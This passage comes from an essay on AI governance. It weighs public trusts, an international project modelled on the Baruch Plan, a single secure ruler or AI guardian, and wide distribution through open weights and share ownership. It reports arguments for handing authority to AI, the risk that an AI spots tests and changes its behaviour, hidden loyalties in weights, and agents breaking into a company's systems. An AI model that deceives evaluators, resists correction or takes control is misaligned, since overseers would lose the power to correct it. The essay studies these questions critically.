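This argument supports giving the public a share of the technology, which is less than its supporters want, because engineers, investors and chip makers contributed too. A novelist who learned to write from library books doesn't owe the library her novel. Knowledge, unlike water from a well, also remains available to everyone after someone uses it. The best reply is that an AI company may use people's writing to build a machine that replaces them, whereas the novelist doesn't put other writers out of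 work. That is a good reason to compensate people, but it falls short of showing that they own the technology.

Contribution is also an awkward basis for sharing equally. A prolific scientist has added far more to the training data than someone who has never written anything down. The girl in Azerbaijan would have a weak claim based on contribution but a much stronger one under the argument from risk, which applies to everyone who stands to be harmed.

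In practice, "the public" usually means a government. Ministers would appoint the managers of a state-owned AI company, and those managers would have the same power as any other owner to forbid uses of the model, including all use by outsiders. If the aim is only access, a government could leave AI companies in private hands and require them to offer their models to schools, hospitals and small firms at a fair price. A regulator could enforce this without running the companies. A country without an AI company would have no such power, so its citizens would depend on the goodwill of another country's regulator.

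### One international project

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June Bernard Baruch, representing the American government at the UN, proposed handing atomic energy to an international authority. The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. It could forbid any country to build a bomb. Countries would negotiate the details of who ran it, but Baruch insisted that none should have a veto over the punishment of violators. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

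The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order, with the weapons banned and destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where countries friendly to the United States had most of the votes. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. Each side could reasonably fear that the trustee would serve the other, and the United States wanted to keep its lead until the trustee had proved itself.

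Several proposals for AI follow the Baruch Plan. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two co-founders suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. Alternatively, they suggested an agreed limit on the rate of progress. They also thought the world would probably need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to audit the most capable systems and restrict their use. Projects below a set level of capability would be exempt from these controls.

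The agency and the joint project are different kinds of trustee. An inspector can stop a company from releasing a model but can't run it, whereas the managers of a joint project could do both. OpenAI's leaders did not say who should appoint the inspectors or the managers. They wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a process for this.

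*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy and colleagues, proposes a consortium controlled by its member states. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its managers could forbid anyone else in the world to compete.

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill instead take as their model Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Each country's votes were roughly proportional to its investment, which at first gave the United States a majority. This arrangement answers an objection that defeated the Baruch Plan, because the leading country would not have to give up its lead to countries that might outvote it. But investors would appoint the trustees, and countries with nothing to invest would depend on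 whatever the investors chose to share. Amodei's suggestion of joint oversight by several elected governments would also leave out billions of people whose governments would not qualify.

### Resources in space

AI could also make it possible to use resources far beyond Earth. Bostrom and colleagues say that self-copying spacecraft could in time reach at least a billion billion stars, if no other civilisation is in the way. Nobody lives around these stars or has done any work on them, so the first premise of the trust argument is at its strongest here, and a trust would take nothing from any present owner.

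The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space, but lawyers disagree about whether a company may keep what it mines there. A 2015 American law lets American companies keep it. The Moon Agreement would leave the decision to a future international regime designed by its members. That regime could presumably forbid mining outside its rules, but it would have little power to stop it unless the countries that own the rockets joined.

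As with the seabed, there may be little time to reach an agreement on space. In a November 2026 discussion described in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Tom Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, considered the possibility that SpaceX will give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They discussed whether the United States could lock rivals out of space, and how rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them. They also discussed the advantages of being first to industrialise the solar system, such as access to scarce orbital slots and to materials that need not be launched from Earth.

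Pardo had the same fear about the ocean floor. There is more to divide in space, so a leading country could promise others a large share and still be richer than anyone has ever been. It has the most reason to make this promise while others can still offer something in return, such as peace on Earth or cooperation on AI.

### A single prize

The main objection to pooling control is that it creates a single target for anyone seeking power. When several companies or countries have advanced AI, someone who seizes one company's or country's systems still faces opposition from the others. If one project holds all advanced AI, a faction of its managers, the country hosting its computers, or someone to whom its models are secretly loyal might be able to take control of it all. A legal monopoly would also deliberately give the project a vast lead, which no single company has today.

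Supporters reply that one well-guarded project is safer than several badly guarded ones. Whether they are right depends on how much a thief gains by taking just one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five separate developers each run a 4 per cent risk of capture, while a joint project with better guards runs 2 per cent. If capturing any one of the five is enough to dominate the world, the separate developers carry a combined risk of about 18 per cent, and pooling is much safer. If a captor needs at least three of the five, the combined risk is about 0.06 per cent, and pooling is much more dangerous. (The sum treats the five risks as independent, which is too kind to the separate developers, since one flaw in common software could expose them all.)

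The objection is strong if rivals would stay close enough to resist one another, as the leading companies could now. It is weaker if one company is about to pull far ahead, because then there will be a single center of power to capture whether or not anyone sets up a trust.

The seabed offers little guidance here, because corrupt managers of the Seabed Authority could sell mining rights cheaply to their friends but couldn't use the minerals to overthrow a government. Atomic energy is a closer match. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American study that Baruch drew on, proposed spreading the authority's plants and stockpiles among many countries. If a government seized those on its own soil, other countries would have a clear warning and plants of their own to fall back on.

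It would be hard to protect AI in the same way. An army marching into a uranium plant is easy to notice, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place. Large data centres are more like the uranium plants. A project could put them in several countries, so that no host country had enough computing power to run a stolen model at full scale.

### What each reply gives up

One safeguard is to bind the trustees to narrow purposes. The Law of the Sea Convention restricts the seabed to peaceful uses, and a charter for AI could forbid weapons, political surveillance and interference in elections. The charter could also require developers to train models to refuse such work, so that the limits would not depend wholly on the trustees' honesty.

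The drawback is a loss of flexibility. People writing the charter before anyone has seen a superintelligence would make mistakes, and trustees who couldn't correct them might have to stand by while a foreseeable disaster happened. But if the trustees could correct the mistakes, they could also loosen the limits on themselves. Someone other than the trustees would also have to enforce the charter, using people or machines that the trustees don't command.

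Dividing the trustees' powers would make it harder for one faction to take control. One body could hold the model weights, another the data centres and a third the right to approve new uses, with members chosen by different countries. A faction would then have to capture several bodies, and any it had not captured could refuse to cooperate with the others.

This makes decisions slower and easier to block. Baruch rejected a veto because a country that broke the rules could have used it to escape punishment. The Soviet Union wanted one because without it the majority could do as it liked. Both dangers were real, and no voting rule removes both. If many bodies must agree before the project can act, it may fail to respond to an attack or to a rival secretly building its own system. It helps to require wide agreement before running a dangerous system but let fewer people stop one, though a small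 group could then shut down a system that hospitals and power stations rely on.

The third reply is to put only the income in trust. There is then no central project to seize, and the worst that dishonest trustees can do is steal the money. This may be enough for anyone who cares mainly about poverty. But it gives up the power to prevent harm and leaves control of the technology with whoever has it now. The girl in Azerbaijan would get a cheque but no more say over the risk it was meant to compensate her for.

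A combination looks better than any of these alone. An international fund could share the income, and an inspectorate could have the power to stop dangerous projects but no ability to run AI systems itself. These trustees could still do serious damage by stopping the wrong projects or taking bribes to ignore dangerous ones, but they would not have the means to rule the world. Several rival developers would remain, but so would some of the race between them.

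The inspectors would need to find every dangerous project and act before it was finished. Someone who thinks they couldn't do this, or that a race among even a few developers will end in disaster, will see little use in an authority that can only forbid projects.

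## The case for leaving control with very few people, or with an AI

The best-known argument for a single supreme authority begins with the case where one missed project could end civilisation. Inspectors who catch ninety-nine dangerous projects out of a hundred have failed in that case, though they would have done well if the hundredth could only ruin the building it is in.

### The urn and the battery

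The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* explains that a white ball is a technology that greatly improves people's lives, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far. Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck, since scientists often can't tell where a discovery will lead until they have made it.

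Bostrom's main example is the nuclear bomb. Building one takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to produce that only governments have managed it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had found that a bomb could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might have banned nuclear research or tried to confiscate every battery. Factions might have bombed one another until so much was destroyed that nobody could find the parts for more bombs.

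Very few people would want to set off such a bomb, but even a tiny share of the world's population is many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten million would do it. That makes 800 among eight billion people, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight.

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly today's, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no institution can make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few will want to do terrible things. Devastation means that at least 15 per cent of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half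 for over a decade. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* points out that Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question.

If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, Nick Bostrom thinks two things would help. One is much better preventive policing, to stop individuals and small groups from causing mass destruction. He imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar fitted with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to anything suspicious. The other is effective global governance, to stop states from, for example, striking first because each fears the other will.

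An authority that could do both would be close to a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a dictator or a dominant AI, but it could also be a world democracy or a set of global rules strong enough to enforce themselves.

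So the hypothesis supports having one effective authority, but it doesn't show that very few people should run it. Those who want a small group usually add that large bodies act slowly and leak secrets. That may be true in an emergency, but it isn't a reason for the same few people to stay in charge afterward.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier and warns against relying too much on governance. A supreme authority could devastate civilisation because nobody could resist its mistakes. The case for one depends on whether that risk is smaller than the risk from weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

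### Seth Herd's argument for a secure ruler

In August 2026, Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, defended an extreme version of this view, in which one person commands a superintelligence. His argument grew out of a debate on LessWrong with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. They exchanged and revised drafts for about a month and published when neither wanted further changes.

Herd would prefer that nobody build superintelligence yet, but he expects that somebody will. He expects that the first systems will probably follow their owners' instructions, and that there will be few owners. He also thinks one owner would be safer than many, because the most vicious of many owners could use their AI to build new weapons first. So he asks what a single owner would do.

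Herd begins his answer by granting that powerful people are somewhat worse than average, but he says that most of them are fond of their children and pets and try to do some charitable work. He thinks nearly everyone wishes other people more good than harm. In his view, how people act depends heavily on their circumstances, and rulers' circumstances have been terrible.

Rulers often feared losing power, because a deposed king might die under torture along with his family. That danger gave them good reason to strike at rivals early.

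Past dictators also didn't know what was going on, because their subordinates told them what they wanted to hear. Around 1959, the Communist Party chief of Ryazan, near Moscow, promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat production. Local officials slaughtered so many animals to reach the target that production collapsed, and the party chief killed himself. Herd believes that famines caused by mistakes like this have killed at least ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice has.

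Greed did much of the remaining harm. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo because he wanted rubber. Russian nobles squeezed their serfs hardest when they were short of money themselves. (Herd says that all he knows about serfdom comes from asking AI models, so that example deserves little weight.)

A ruler with a loyal and honest superintelligence would have none of these problems. Nobody could overthrow him, the AI would tell him the truth if he asked, and he could make everyone else richer than a king without noticing the cost. He would also have centuries to reflect. Critics could safely call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and he could ask the AI whether any of their criticism was fair. Herd concludes that secure power "purifies": most people who began with slightly more kindness than cruelty would become better over time, though someone horrible might not.

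Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent. These are his own guesses, and he says he is very uncertain. They also depend on what he counts as good. His ranges leave almost no room for outcomes in between, partly because he would call it fairly good if a ruler locked the whole future into his own traditional values and everyone was happy. Someone who cares about having a say would call that a disaster, and could put the chance of a good outcome far lower while agreeing with Herd about everything that would happen.

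Herd thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, because the other members could outweigh a terrible one. He says it would be better still if the group took direction from a democratic process or some other way of finding out what the public wants. Such a group would be close to a board of trustees, except that it would be too secure for the public to do anything if its members stopped listening.

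### Why a secure ruler might not improve

cousin_it's essay argues that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. Leopold is his main example too. The same man, in the same years, treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. Herd can answer that only the Congo had rubber, but Leopold would have liked more money from the Belgians as well, and they had a parliament. Greed explains why he wanted the rubber, and the difference in power explains why he could get it by terror. A ruler with a superintelligence would have no use for anyone's rubber, but nothing would hold him back if he wanted something else.

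cousin_it adds that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, but this didn't protect them, because settlers wanted their land. Herd replies that superintelligence would make land and everything else plentiful. cousin_it is still worried, because a ruler with plenty to give away could give it to somebody else. He might have new creatures made to his own taste and lose interest in the existing ones. Or he might mean well but force his religion or ideology on everybody.

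The ruler Herd imagines must also want the truth. cousin_it thinks that rulers want yes-men and will order a yes-man AI, and he cites the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what officials could do with it. Herd replies that an AI able to outthink everyone would be unlikely to flatter its owner by accident, so the owner would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking. But he concedes that leaders tend to collect flatterers and that people avoid anyone who raises painful questions. A reader of the debate doubted that comfort improves people at all, and asked what would become of a three-year-old who got everything he asked for and never faced a difficulty unless he requested one.

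An AI could treat people as kindly as owners treat their pets and still not leave them free. Many owners love their dogs, but they also neuter them, choose their food and decide when they should die. Elon Musk has said that people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives.

The person who ends up with sole control will also not be picked at random. Herd thinks that fewer than one person in a hundred is plainly sadistic towards most others, but he accepts that such people are more common at the top. If they make up one in two hundred of the population and are ten times as common among those who could seize a superintelligence, the chance that one of them takes control is 5 per cent. If they are thirty times as common, it is 15 per cent. Nobody has measured how much more common they are. Herd notes that people also gain power by seeming trustworthy, which is true of elections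 and company boards but less true of coups. He admits that a decent person might decline to take over even if they could do so without bloodshed.

The evidence on both sides is thin, because nobody has ever held power that was both absolute and secure. Herd uses this fact to discount the record of past tyrants, which is partly fair. But it also means that his own claim has no examples to support it, and he describes the support from psychology as indirect. When so little is known, it matters a great deal whether a mistake can be corrected, as a country can correct a bad constitution by amending it. If the world gave one man permanent power and he didn't improve, it could not take that power back.

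### An AI as the guardian

An obedient superintelligence would have to make many decisions for its owner. If he told it to end hunger, it would have to work out whether it may move a million farmers off their land, how much delay he would accept to avoid this, and whether he would feel differently tomorrow. It could ask him, but it would choose how to frame the question. If he consulted it about everything, including how to be a better person, it would become hard to say which of them is in control.

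Some people would rather give control to the AI openly. An AI has no children to enrich and does not need to die, so there would be no fights over succession. It could listen to every person on Earth individually, which no parliament can do. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which several AI leaders have cited as an inspiration, machines called Minds run a rich and tolerant society where humans mostly enjoy themselves.

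Supporters also cite self-driving cars. They argue that if the software is statistically safer, people should drive much less, and that if an AI can prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it may be irrational or even unethical (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

This argument works well for cars because everyone agrees on what a crash is. Engineers can compare millions of journeys, and a manufacturer can recall a faulty model. People agree less on what a well-run society is. Some would accept slower growth for more equality, or more danger for more freedom, and they can't settle those disagreements by counting accidents.

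### The dispute of November 2026

Mills reported for the news site Axios on 25 November 2026 that this view was common inside Anthropic. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted a slide from several years earlier, revealed in a lawsuit, that summed up the better world Anthropic envisioned as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

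The slide is weak evidence of what the company wants. A critic of Anthropic quoted it more fully that day, and in that version the phrase appears in brackets, inside a question about what the vision should be in 5, 10 or 15 years. Whoever wrote the slide may have been serious, joking or making fun of the idea. The unnamed sources are better evidence that some employees hold the view, but readers can't tell how many.

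Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and didn't mention the slide. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says people shouldn't give up self-determination even if it is true, and that the argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

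Amodei distinguishes governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating such tasks is often good, but not always. He would limit how far AI systems build their own successors without human supervision, and he says no single decision-maker should settle which tasks to automate.

An AI that drives a car is doing a task, not governing, but other cases are harder to classify. Mills cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei described one possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Amodei was speculating, not making a proposal, and he suggested that human values could guide the distribution. Deciding who gets what is a large part of politics, so an AI that set everybody's income would be governing them, even if an elected parliament had switched it on.

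Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI three days before the Axios article appeared. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that he made the statement after an Anthropic employee claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's AI. Nobody had yet checked the proof. Wang wrote that he wanted a future in which "all humans have greater agency and empowerment".

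In the same statement, Wang said it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field. If he is right, people can refuse a handover only by not building such an AI or by not letting it act freely. Wang said the industry would have to leave its "default path". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he also cited a call by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for AI developers to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving customers instead of to AI that improves itself. This would slow progress toward such an AI but would not rule it out.

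Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. All of them have something to sell, and Mills (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Anthropic had listed its shares the week before. Executives can easily say that people should stay in charge, so their statements reveal little about what they would do if keeping people in charge became expensive.

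### A handover that nobody chooses

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in a Harvard lecture in October, which he adapted as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he worries that competition will push firms to hand their decisions to AI, and he says that many people in the industry expect AI to end up in charge. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that these people agree because they think the outcome is "inevitable", not because they think it is good.

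Preventing AI from taking over may require someone to hold it back, possibly a small group. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* criticises Ball's own remedies for this. By its account, they include restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The magazine is hostile to Ball and may be making his plan sound neater than it is. But the problem is real, since people would be tempted to capture any authority strong enough to stop an AI takeover.

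### Testing and correcting a guardian

Good behaviour before a guardian takes power is weak evidence of how they will behave afterwards, because a patient schemer will act like an honest guardian for as long as other people can dismiss them. Herd's claim is even harder to test. It concerns what people become once they are secure, so the only full test would be to make somebody secure.

An AI has some advantages here over a human candidate. Its developers can run copies of it through thousands of simulated situations, including some in which it appears to have won. They can also look inside it, and better methods might one day show them its real aims. For now, though, an AI may recognise a test and change its behaviour, and the cheating that Christiano describes is a reason to expect this.

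Even a perfect test of an AI's honesty wouldn't settle whose values it should serve. Somebody has to decide how to train it, and a guardian that kept to its training could impose the opinions of a few engineers in 2027 on people living in 2300. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to guardians on the grounds that superior knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to rule others, and that objection would still apply.

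A guardian that turned out badly would also need correcting. If other people can cut the power to its data centres or refuse to renew its mandate, they can correct it, which makes it more like a trustee with unusually wide powers. If they can't, they depend on its willingness to correct itself. Herd's ruler is deliberately placed beyond other people's correction, because Herd expects security to make him kind, and anyone able to remove him would be a threat.

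But a ruler can be safe without being impossible to remove. Kings feared losing power because they might be killed when they lost it, whereas a prime minister who loses an election can usually retire safely. If fear makes rulers cruel, a safe retirement would remove much of that fear, and the public could keep the power to dismiss them. Bostrom's argument is also compatible with the public having this power. Stopping someone from building a bomb out of a battery requires an authority that can overrule the bomber, but voters could still replace the people who run it.

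## The case for spreading control widely

The people who run a powerful authority might refuse to leave when voted out, so some people want many independent holders of advanced AI, each able to resist the others. In the village, several households would dig their own wells. Nobody would need to know whether the baker was an honest trustee, because a villager he cheated could get water next door.

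### Access for everyone

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in *All Watched Over* (2026) that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether it is a government, a safety-conscious laboratory or even a well-behaved AI. He says the United States has thrived for 250 years because of its checks and balances, rather than because all its presidents were saints or geniuses. Wide access to strong AI could support such checks. For example, an opposition party could test the government's budget forecasts with a system as good as the government's own.

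Barak accepts that AI is dangerous, but points out that governments have used real dangers to justify taking away people's freedom before. There really were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy years, and American intelligence agencies really were pursuing terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed their surveillance. He thinks the loss of liberty wasn't worth it in either case. He also doubts that anyone can reach a decentralised future by centralising power first, since bloody revolutions have often ended in authoritarian rule.

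But someone who uses AI through a company's website does not control it. The company can raise the price, change the model overnight or close the account. Broad access therefore helps people to check one another, but does much less to check the company that provides it. Barak works for OpenAI, which sells access and so would benefit from his proposal, though he says the views are his own.

### Open weights

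If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take the model back. A hospital can run it on its own machines, adapt it and keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt. Outsiders can also search the weights for a hidden loyalty, though they may well miss one.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he doubts that open models alone will do much to reduce the concentration of power. He compares them with open operating systems, which anyone may use, although Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market.

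The concentration of compute is another reason to doubt that letting everyone download a model spreads control widely. If a university and a cloud company download the same model, and the company has ten thousand times as many chips, the company can run ten thousand copies for each one the university runs, enough to serve as a workforce rather than a single assistant.

Barak concedes part of this. Hobbyists in the 1970s wanted to free computing from the makers of giant mainframes, and they succeeded because computers became small and cheap. AI improves with more chips, data and electricity, so the best systems are moving into ever larger data centres. He replies that legislators and institutions can still choose how to distribute the benefits. They can, but then people are relying on the law to check the large companies, and open weights add little to that check.

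Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best AI from no more than a year earlier. A household could therefore have its own model as good as last year's best, but it would still be behind the current best.

The supply of open models also depends on a few publishers. In a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the highest-scoring open models came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. If these companies stopped publishing models, people would keep the ones they had, but those would soon fall behind.

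### Technologies that favour defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants developers to prioritise inventions that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software that is hard to break into. He calls this programme "d/acc". The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things.

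Inventions that help defenders matter because many separate holders of advanced technology can stay independent only while defending is easier than attacking. When cannon were poor, a small town with good walls could defy a king with a much larger army. If AI gives defenders that kind of advantage again, a weak holder won't need a powerful protector, and nobody will need to watch every possible attacker.

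Aguirre mentions the same programme as a way to make society sturdier. He thinks any capability somebody develops will probably spread in the long run, because it is software and people find it useful. Society would then need defences whether or not governments restrict open models.

However, defenders have the harder job because they must prepare for every kind of attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. Both sides also share some tools, since an AI that finds software flaws for engineers to repair will find them for a thief too.

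### A balance of four powers

Others would use law to balance power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that lawmakers go wrong by treating all AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. Some AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and choose what news people see. Because of these roles, the article counts such systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and business, though not as persons.

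The article distinguishes five kinds of power: economic, physical, authoritative (making decisions that bind others), epistemic (shaping what people know) and narrative (shaping the stories they tell about events). Lawmakers would work out how much of each kind every actor holds, and give each actor ways to check the others. The approach is modelled on a federal constitution, in which states and the central government restrain one another.

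It is useful to separate the kinds of power because a company may be weak in one and dominant in another. A developer with no weapons and a small share of the economy might still shape what a billion people believe about an election. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also complain that rules based on product safety tend to cover particular uses of AI and apply only after the company has settled the design. By then it may be too late to ask whether the company should have had so much power over the design.

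But one actor can check another only if the two are independent. If a company can retrain its AI whenever it likes, the company and the AI are one power, and counting them as two makes society look better balanced than it is. An AI that the company can't retrain may restrain the company, but then someone else has to restrain the AI. The scheme also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers no protection against an autocrat abroad.

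### Shares for anyone who can buy them

Nick Bostrom used his urn of inventions to argue for a strong central authority, but he has also proposed a way to spread ownership. Under the plan in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), one or more companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work, and people and governments all over the world could buy shares in them.

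Shared ownership of the leading company is meant to discourage governments from seizing it or racing against it. A foreign government that owns part of the company has less reason to sabotage it or rush to overtake it. Rich and powerful shareholders at home have a reason to stop their own government from confiscating it. The host government could still set safety rules and halt dangerous work, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company might also put data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort if the host broke its promises.

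Bostrom's example has three classes of share, all of which earn profits:

- Class A shares carry one vote each, and anyone in the world may buy them.
- Class B shares carry ten votes each. Only citizens of countries that accept an agreed framework for responsible AI may buy them.
- Class C shares carry a thousand votes each. The same restriction applies, and the company could reserve them for its founders and other key parties.

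He says these numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but they show how far ownership can differ from control. If 90 per cent of the shares were class A, 9 per cent class B and 1 per cent class C, the class C holders would cast about 85 per cent of the votes.

People with no savings would have no vote. The girl in Azerbaijan would depend on her government, a charity or a religious organisation to buy shares for her and ask her what she wanted. Many people with savings wouldn't vote either, because fund managers would do it for them. Bostrom notes that three such firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, already control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. People not yet born would have no shares unless somebody held some in trust for them.

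Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but asks which realistic alternative would give them more. He compares his model with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates that share ownership worldwide scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A project in which every American had an equal stake would score about 0.96, because the other 95.8 per cent of humanity would have none.

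That is a fair point about profits, but it is less convincing about control because the comparison leaves out the different classes of share. If a few hundred people held the class C shares in the example above, the coefficient for votes would be over 0.98, which is worse than the American project's. Americans could also vote out the government that ran their project, whereas the class A shareholders could never outvote the founders.

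In the version with a single company, governments would help it gain a big lead, perhaps by denying chips to its competitors. Millions of people might then own the company while its directors had all the control, which brings back the problem of a single prize. Bostrom takes no side between one company and several. He calls the version with several "basically the status quo". He says he doesn't have very high conviction in the model, and he offers it only for the period before full superintelligence. He expects that the faster AI develops, the more will depend on whoever happens to hold key positions at the time. Shareholders could do little about those people in a week-long crisis.

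### Why a balance might not last

Unlike water from a well, a strong AI may be able to help its holder build a stronger one. It might also invent weapons that nobody else can defend against. Countries have maintained balances of power before, but this may be harder with AI than with navies, which took years to build and whose ships neighbouring countries could count.

A lead in AI matters more when progress is faster. In a hypothetical example, two holders' systems improve at the same rate, but one is always six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. The trailing holder might be able to resist the leader in the first case, but probably not in the second.

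Fear of falling behind could also upset the balance, because a holder who suspects that a rival is close to a breakthrough has a reason to attack now or skip safety tests. The winner may be the least scrupulous holder, which is partly why Seth Herd prefers a single secure ruler. Nuclear deterrence has worked partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI attack might be a long series of thefts and breakdowns that nobody could trace.

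Wide distribution also makes it harder to stop the few people who would set off something like Bostrom's battery bomb. A few holders might be able to watch each other closely, but with a billion, somebody would have to check what was running on every machine, including home computers once they were powerful enough. A police force that could do this could also read everyone's messages and shut down other people's AI while running its own. The village has the same problem if all its wells draw on one underground lake, because a household with a big enough pump can drain the lake, and only someone with authority over every household can prevent it.

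Dividing the monitoring among several bodies that must all consent to it could make this less dangerous. The argument is also about AI far stronger than today's, so someone could accept all of it and still want to spread current models as widely as possible, because many people with decent AI may be harder to subdue than people with none.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. By May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. Its figures for particular skills are higher, at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026 and six to seven months in hacking and related skills in October.

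AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also tested hacking skills in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June, roughly matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in the institute's earlier tests. The gap may be closing, but Epoch AI's later figure for hacking is at the upper end of this range, and its estimates for general ability show no such trend.

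A short lag between open and closed models doesn't mean that they are nearly equal. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that the lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, likewise found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. These comparisons also usually start from the day a closed model goes on sale, though its developer may have been using it privately for some time before.

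These figures are somewhat reassuring for people who want to spread control. At the current pace, a company that misuses an exclusive model has only months before others can run something as good. But in the kind of intelligence explosion that Ajeya Cotra describes, the same lag could equal years of progress at today's rate. Open models would then be a poor defence against the leader when people most needed one.

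People who fear misuse see the lag between closed and open models as a deadline for preparing defences. If a closed model can help attack a power station, an open one may be able to do the same within months, and its users can remove the safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warns that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

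### Using the delay

Defenders could use these months if developers released strong models in stages. The people who maintain important software would get a new model first and could find and repair flaws before anyone else had an equally good tool. Vetted customers would get access next, then the public. Developers would publish weights last, if at all. Aguirre favours tiered access of this kind, based on how risky each system is.

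Open models can help with defence too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated and says an extortion gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

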